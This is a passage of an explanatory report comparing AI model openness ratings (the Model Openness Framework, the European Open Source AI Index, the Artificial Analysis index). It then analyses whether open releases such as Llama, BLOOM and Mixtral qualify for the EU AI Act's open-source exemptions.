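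The scores are for the models' instruction-tuned versions. The MOF column is inferred from the framework's rules and what each developer published, so entries in the Model Openness Tool could differ.

All three tests put OLMo at or near the top and Llama 2 at or near the bottom. Mixtral is the hardest to place in the MOF. Class III requires a data card, although LF AI & Data's documentation for the tool also allows a model card with the same information. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford's foundation-model research centre, CRFM, quotes a statement in which Mistral calls some of its models "Open-Source" but says it keeps "the training logic for models and the datasets used in training" proprietary. A strict reader would therefore give Mixtral no class, but the tool's form might still accept a page of generalities and the model would then earn Class III.

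Mixtral would pass a test based only on the licence of the weights and BLOOM would fail it, yet the leaderboard gives BLOOM three times Mixtral's score. On the OSI's forum, one participant asked in *Report from BLOOM working group* why the OSI was studying BLOOM at all, since its licence made it proprietary whatever else the developers had released. Another, in *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, accepted that BLOOMZ should fail because of its licence but argued that access to data and source code matters more. On that view, Mistral's permissively licensed weights are "not a very meaningful form of openness" when everything used to make them is secret.

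Both are reasonable, because they serve different users. Mixtral is more useful to someone who wants to sell a product, while BLOOM is much more useful to someone who wants to study how training data affects a model.

### One criterion or many

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse oppose tests based on a single criterion because companies will lobby to weaken it. They cite fair trade coffee, which began as a movement to give farmers better terms before large companies such as Starbucks and Nestlé adopted the label and diluted its standards. If open-source status depended only on a licence, a developer could put an OSI-approved licence on the weights, which reveal the least about how a model works, and claim the benefits. They wrote with the EU AI Act in mind, but companies have the same incentive wherever the label is valuable.

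Almost half of the text generators in their survey look open if the only criterion is whether the weights are available, but only a handful do if it is whether the developer disclosed the instruction tuning.

A graded scale has the opposite weakness, because almost every vendor can claim some openness. Even ChatGPT, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse included as a closed reference point, got half a point. Users also can't tell from a score of 7 out of 14 whether they may sell a product built on the model. Buyers and regulators eventually need a yes or no, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept this and suggest that a regulator could set a cutoff on their scale. But companies would then lobby over the cutoff and the weighting, as the two researchers expect. They predict that companies will argue for giving the most weight to the easiest dimensions. A graded test probably makes manipulation easier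 to see, because the individual judgements are public, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

The MOF combines the two approaches. Openness is binary for each component, as Le Hors puts it, and only completeness is graded. Unlike the leaderboard, the MOF doesn't let good documentation offset a restrictive licence, but it does give developers credit for releasing more than the minimum. The drawback is that BLOOM and Llama 2 both get no class, although researchers can learn far more from BLOOM. The MOF is a good guide to what people may do with a model that qualifies, but it provides almost no information about models that don't.

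### The rankings since 2024

The leaderboard began in July 2023 and grew to more than 50 models. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) replaced it in February 2025 with the European Open Source AI Index, because many people wanted specific guidance, such as which models to use in teaching, rather than an enormous table. The index has search filters and written guides, and also covers models for images, code, video and audio.

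Its list of 27 August 2026 has about 120 entries and appears to run from most to least open. YuLan, from a Chinese university, comes first, followed by Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative, BLOOMZ and OLMo. Small differences in position probably mean little, since tied models seem to be in reverse alphabetical order. All five Llama entries are in the bottom third, and the highest of them is Llama 4, still the newest. Two other Meta releases, the speech recognition model Omnilingual ASR and the small language model MobileLLM, are in the top 20, so Meta can publish far more than it does for Llama. OpenAI's GPT-OSS is near the middle.

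LLM360's Crystal is among the bottom 15 in the index, yet CrystalCoder, which seems to be the same model or a closely related one, passed the OSI's test. LLM360's self-certification may have been too generous, or the index entry may be incomplete.

The European Open Source AI Index has also moved closer to the MOF on licences. The licence criterion in its *BLOOMZ* entry now requires OSI-approved licences to cover the whole project, including its data and training code, and no longer mentions RAIL. This has lowered BLOOMZ's rating only a little, because the licence is still just one of about 14 features.

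Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gives licences much more weight. Its *Openness Index Methodology* sets out six components, each worth up to 3 points: access to the weights and their licence, access to the data and its licence, and disclosure of the training method and the licence for its code. Licences therefore account for half of the points. The company converts the total, out of 18, to a scale of 0 to 100. A model with permissively licensed weights and no other disclosure would score 33. A closed model that people can use only through an API would still get 2 points for access, or 11 out of 100.

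The same release can get very different results on these scales. Suppose a university publishes and documents everything about a model but forbids commercial use of any of it. The release could score 13 out of 14, or 93%, under Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's 2024 rules. It would score 11 out of 18, or 61%, on the Artificial Analysis scale, and it would have no MOF class.

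## Does a class under the framework qualify a model for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions?

No MOF class qualifies a model for the open-source exemptions in the EU AI Act. The Act has its own conditions, and neither its open-source provisions nor the European Commission's guidelines on them mention the MOF or the OSAID. A Class III release will usually satisfy the conditions on licences and published information. But the class does not show whether the developer makes money from access to the model, or whether the model is powerful enough to lose the exemptions.

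The Act regulates both AI models and AI systems, which are products built from models, such as chatbots. It has a separate open-source exemption for each.

### The exemption for AI systems

Article 2(12), quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, such as those for law enforcement, or practices that Article 5 bans. It also does not cover systems under Article 50, which requires providers to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to mark generated content. A chatbot is therefore not exempt under Article 2(12), however open its model is.

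*What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) concludes that the exemption in Article 2(12) covers only systems with minimal or no risk, such as spam filters, and is "not relevant" even for these because the Act imposes no duties on their providers. This is almost right, but Article 4 does impose one. It originally required every provider to make sure that its staff understood AI, and an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), softened this into a duty to support their learning. The exemption presumably lifts the softened duty too, but it lifts little else.

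Article 25(4) could also help developers of Class II releases. It exempts suppliers of open-source tools and components, other than general-purpose models, from having to document them for companies that build them into high-risk systems.

### The exemptions for general-purpose models

Developers of language models have more to gain from Articles 53(2) and 54(6), which cover general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even free of charge.

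The European Commission's *Article 53* and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduce the provider's main duties and the exemptions from them.

| Duty | If the model qualifies as open source |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Falls away |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Falls away |
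| Appoint a representative in the EU (providers based elsewhere) | Falls away |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Remains |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Remains |

The technical documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. Providers hand it over only when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks for it.

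Lawmakers kept the copyright policy and the training summary mandatory for open-source models because, according to *Recital 104* of the Act, an open release "does not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the training data. That reasoning doesn't fit a Class I model, whose developer has already published the datasets, but the developer must still write the summary using the AI Office's template.

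To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and usage. The model must also not present systemic risk. The Commission presumes such risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it can designate models trained with less compute if they have comparable capabilities or impact. A provider can contest the classification. If the challenge fails, the provider has all the duties in the table whatever the licence, plus others, including testing the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft.

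Most people who fine-tune someone else's model do not need an exemption, because the Commission treats them as providers only if their changes used more than a third of the original training compute.

### What counts as a free and open-source licence

The Commission explained its interpretation of these conditions in guidelines published in July 2025. A licence must give everyone the right to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and it fails if any one of these is missing. Four kinds of restriction disqualify it:

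- allowing only non-commercial or research use;
- forbidding people to pass on the model or its components;
- requiring another licence once a product has more than a certain number of users;
- requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

Licensors may ask for credit and require others to share modified versions on the same or comparable terms. They may also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't unfairly single out particular groups. The provider may verify users' identities before a download, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

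Paid access also disqualifies a model. The Commission's examples of monetisation include letting academics use a model free while charging companies, selling support without which the model doesn't work, and offering the model only on the provider's own website, where users must pay or view advertising. Requiring users' personal data also counts as monetisation, unless the provider uses the data only for the model's security. Optional support and premium versions are allowed if the model itself remains free.

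The guidelines' treatment of optional paid support is more generous than the recital it interprets. Under the European Commission's *Recital 103*, components monetised "through the provision of technical support or other services" should not benefit from the exemptions, apart from transactions between microenterprises. Read literally, this could exclude any company that sells help with its own open model. Article 53(2) doesn't mention money, and recitals are not binding, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes about Recital 102. The guidelines aren't binding either. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, so a company that relies on them to sell optional support takes a small legal risk.

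### Changes in 2026

The Digital Omnibus became applicable on 27 July 2026 and did not change the wording of Article 53(2). Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Omnibus, lists no change to the other open-source exemptions. The Omnibus added to Article 5 a ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. An open-source licence does not excuse them, because the exemption in Article 2(12) does not cover banned practices. The rules for high-risk systems will now start in December 2027 and August 2028.

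Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models a year later, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The European Commission also accepts complaints from companies that build on these models, through a channel described in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). If a provider wrongly claimed the exemption and withheld documentation, companies building on its model could report it.

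### Llama and BLOOM under the licence test

Llama does not qualify for the exemptions, because Meta's threshold of 700 million monthly users matches one of the Commission's examples of a disqualifying restriction. Llama 4's exclusion of Europeans is also hard to reconcile with a right of access for everyone. The guidelines' section on open source does not name any models, so the conclusion that Llama does not qualify is an inference, though a safe one.

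Meta could instead argue that it never placed Llama 4 on the EU market. Under the guidelines, a developer outside the EU can avoid becoming the provider by clearly excluding all distribution and use of the model there, including in other companies' products. A company that then brought a product built with the model to the EU would take on the provider's duties. But Meta lets Europeans use products that others build with Llama 4, so its exclusion probably isn't complete enough. If Meta is the provider, it has until August 2027 to produce the full documentation, because Llama 4 came out before August 2025.

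BLOOM is a closer case. It gets no MOF class because of its list of forbidden uses, but the Commission allows restrictions aimed at serious risks, so BLOOM might qualify for the exemption if every item on the list is narrow enough. Osborne's slides place BLOOM under OpenRAIL, a type of licence that, according to a comparison table in the slides, lets the licensor restrict usage later. This could be another obstacle, because the Commission expects a licence to guarantee that the provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict the model's use. Still, a model with no MOF class can have a reasonable claim to the exemption.

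### From Class III to Article 53(2)

No official text matches MOF classes to the conditions in the Act. The following mapping is inferred from the Act, the guidelines and the MOF's component list.

| Condition | What Class III helps to document | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Free and open-source licence | Accepted licences for the weights, architecture and documents | Little, if the developer applied the licences correctly |
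| Public weights | Final parameters | Whether users must pay or hand over personal data |
| Public information on architecture | Architecture code and technical report | Little |
| Public information on usage | Model card and evaluation results | Instructions and tools for building the model into a system |
| No monetisation | Nothing | How the provider earns money from the model |
| No systemic risk | Nothing | Training compute and any designation by the Commission |

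Class III developers are more likely to unknowingly fail the condition on usage information than any other. The Commission expects the provider to describe the model's inputs, outputs, capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of integrating it, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools. A good model card covers most of this, but inference code, which would help most with integration, belongs to Class II. A developer with a thin model card could claim Class III and still not meet the condition.

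Class III also requires evaluation results and a data card, which Article 53(2) does not. A developer who published neither could qualify for the exemption without reaching any MOF class.

Suppose the laboratory behind Heron-7B, the fictional Class II model, trained it on 5 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Heron is therefore probably a general-purpose model, but it would have needed nearly 50 times as much compute to reach the systemic-risk threshold. Because it also has open licences and a full model card, it should qualify for the exemptions.

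Suppose the laboratory starts asking everyone who downloads Heron for an email address and uses the addresses for marketing. Heron's components, licences and class would stay the same, but the Commission would treat this like charging a price, and the laboratory would lose the exemption.

Whether or not Heron qualifies for the exemptions, the laboratory needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training content. Heron's data card would be a useful starting point for the summary, but Class III doesn't require the card to follow the AI Office's template.

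### Does the exemption reward openwashing?

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had this exemption in mind when they warned in 2024 against tests based only on a licence. They feared that companies would openwash their models to escape the documentation duties that closed models face. In *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, Jordan Maris, a policy analyst at the OSI, calls the exemption imprecise and lists its exploitation for openwashing as one of the events that led to the OSAID.

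The guidelines deal with half of this problem, because a company can no longer expect to get the exemption by calling a restrictive licence open source. The French consultancy inno3 argues in *Open Source and AI* that the Act's definition covers supposedly open models with restrictive terms, and names Llama and Mistral 7B-Instruct. The guidelines suggest that Llama does not qualify. Mistral's case is different because its open models are, according to Osborne, under Apache 2.0, which does not restrict use.

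The other half of the warning still holds. A model like Mixtral, with a permissive licence and secret data, could qualify for the exemption if its provider published adequate information on its architecture and usage. The provider would then have fewer duties to document the training than a closed model's provider, even though outsiders know little about how either model was trained. The justification in Recital 102 is that publishing the weights and some information about a model should count as a high level of transparency. That conflicts with the standards of both the OSI and the MOF, since Mixtral failed the OSI's 2024 review and probably gets no MOF class.

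Even with the exemption, providers must publish the training summary, and the AI Office can still demand information. The most powerful models get no exemption. The exemption probably helps small developers outside Europe most, because they would otherwise have to find a representative there. A large company that already documents its models internally would benefit much less.

### Claims to have guided or shaped the rules

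The Linux Foundation presents its work as an aid to compliance. In its guide for developers, published three months before the Commission's guidelines, Osborne advises them to check their licence against Recital 102 and points them to the MOF's recommended licences and to OpenMDW. The advice is sensible because the MOF's licence rule is at least as strict as the Commission's about restrictions on use, but it covers only one of the conditions for the exemptions.

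In the September 2025 slides, Osborne goes further, stating that OpenMDW "complies" with the Act's definition of a free and open-source licence. This is very likely true for version 1.0. Version 1.1 ends a user's rights if the user brings certain copyright suits, and the guidelines don't discuss such clauses. Under either version, a release of weights with no usable documentation would not qualify for the exemptions.

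The OSI's best-supported claim concerns the Code of Practice, not the guidelines. Providers can voluntarily follow the code to show compliance. In *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, the OSI says it objected to early drafts that expected providers to have acceptable use policies, which conflict with open-source licensing. The third draft, in March 2025, made these policies optional. Osborne also credits open-source advocates with the change, but doesn't single out the OSI.

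The OSI wrote to the Commission about mislabelled models in April 2025, three months before the guidelines appeared. Its letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI* (2025), describes the exemption as one for systems that anyone may "use, study, modify and share". The guidelines exclude the kind of licence that the OSI objects to, but the timing alone does not show that the letter had any effect. The Commission's four rights are access, use, modification and distribution, which leaves out studying a model, the freedom for which training data matters most. If the OSI hoped to bring the OSAID's data requirements into the exemption, it did not succeed.

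### Proposals for European funding

The MOF may have better prospects in public funding, where the EU can set conditions without changing the Act. In June 2026 the Commission announced an Open Source Strategy, which promotes open-source technology in public administration and critical infrastructure. It does not seem to have settled what open-source AI is. The following month, *Europe and Open Source AI* (Baker, 2026) still described the definition as unsettled and said that EU projects would have to start without one.

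Mitchell Baker, a co-founder of Mozilla, proposes that AI model projects seeking public money should have to meet the OSAID at a minimum. Projects that are in higher MOF classes or meet the Digital Public Goods Alliance's AI standard, which requires all training data to be available, would get more money and computing time. Baker would also reserve a fixed share of public computing capacity for open projects. She wants an EU body to publish criteria for the Act's exemptions, but the Commission had done so for general-purpose models a year earlier.

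The two parts of the funding proposal overlap. A project that meets the OSAID needs only evaluation material and a few documents to reach Class II, so the lower classes would add little to the minimum. Class I requires much more, mainly because of the datasets. The EU could get nearly the same result by paying extra for published data.

The MOF relies on self-assessment, which would also be harder to trust if money depended on the result. If a higher class brought computing time worth millions of euros, the EU would need someone to check that the files exist, the licences are valid and the documentation is usable.
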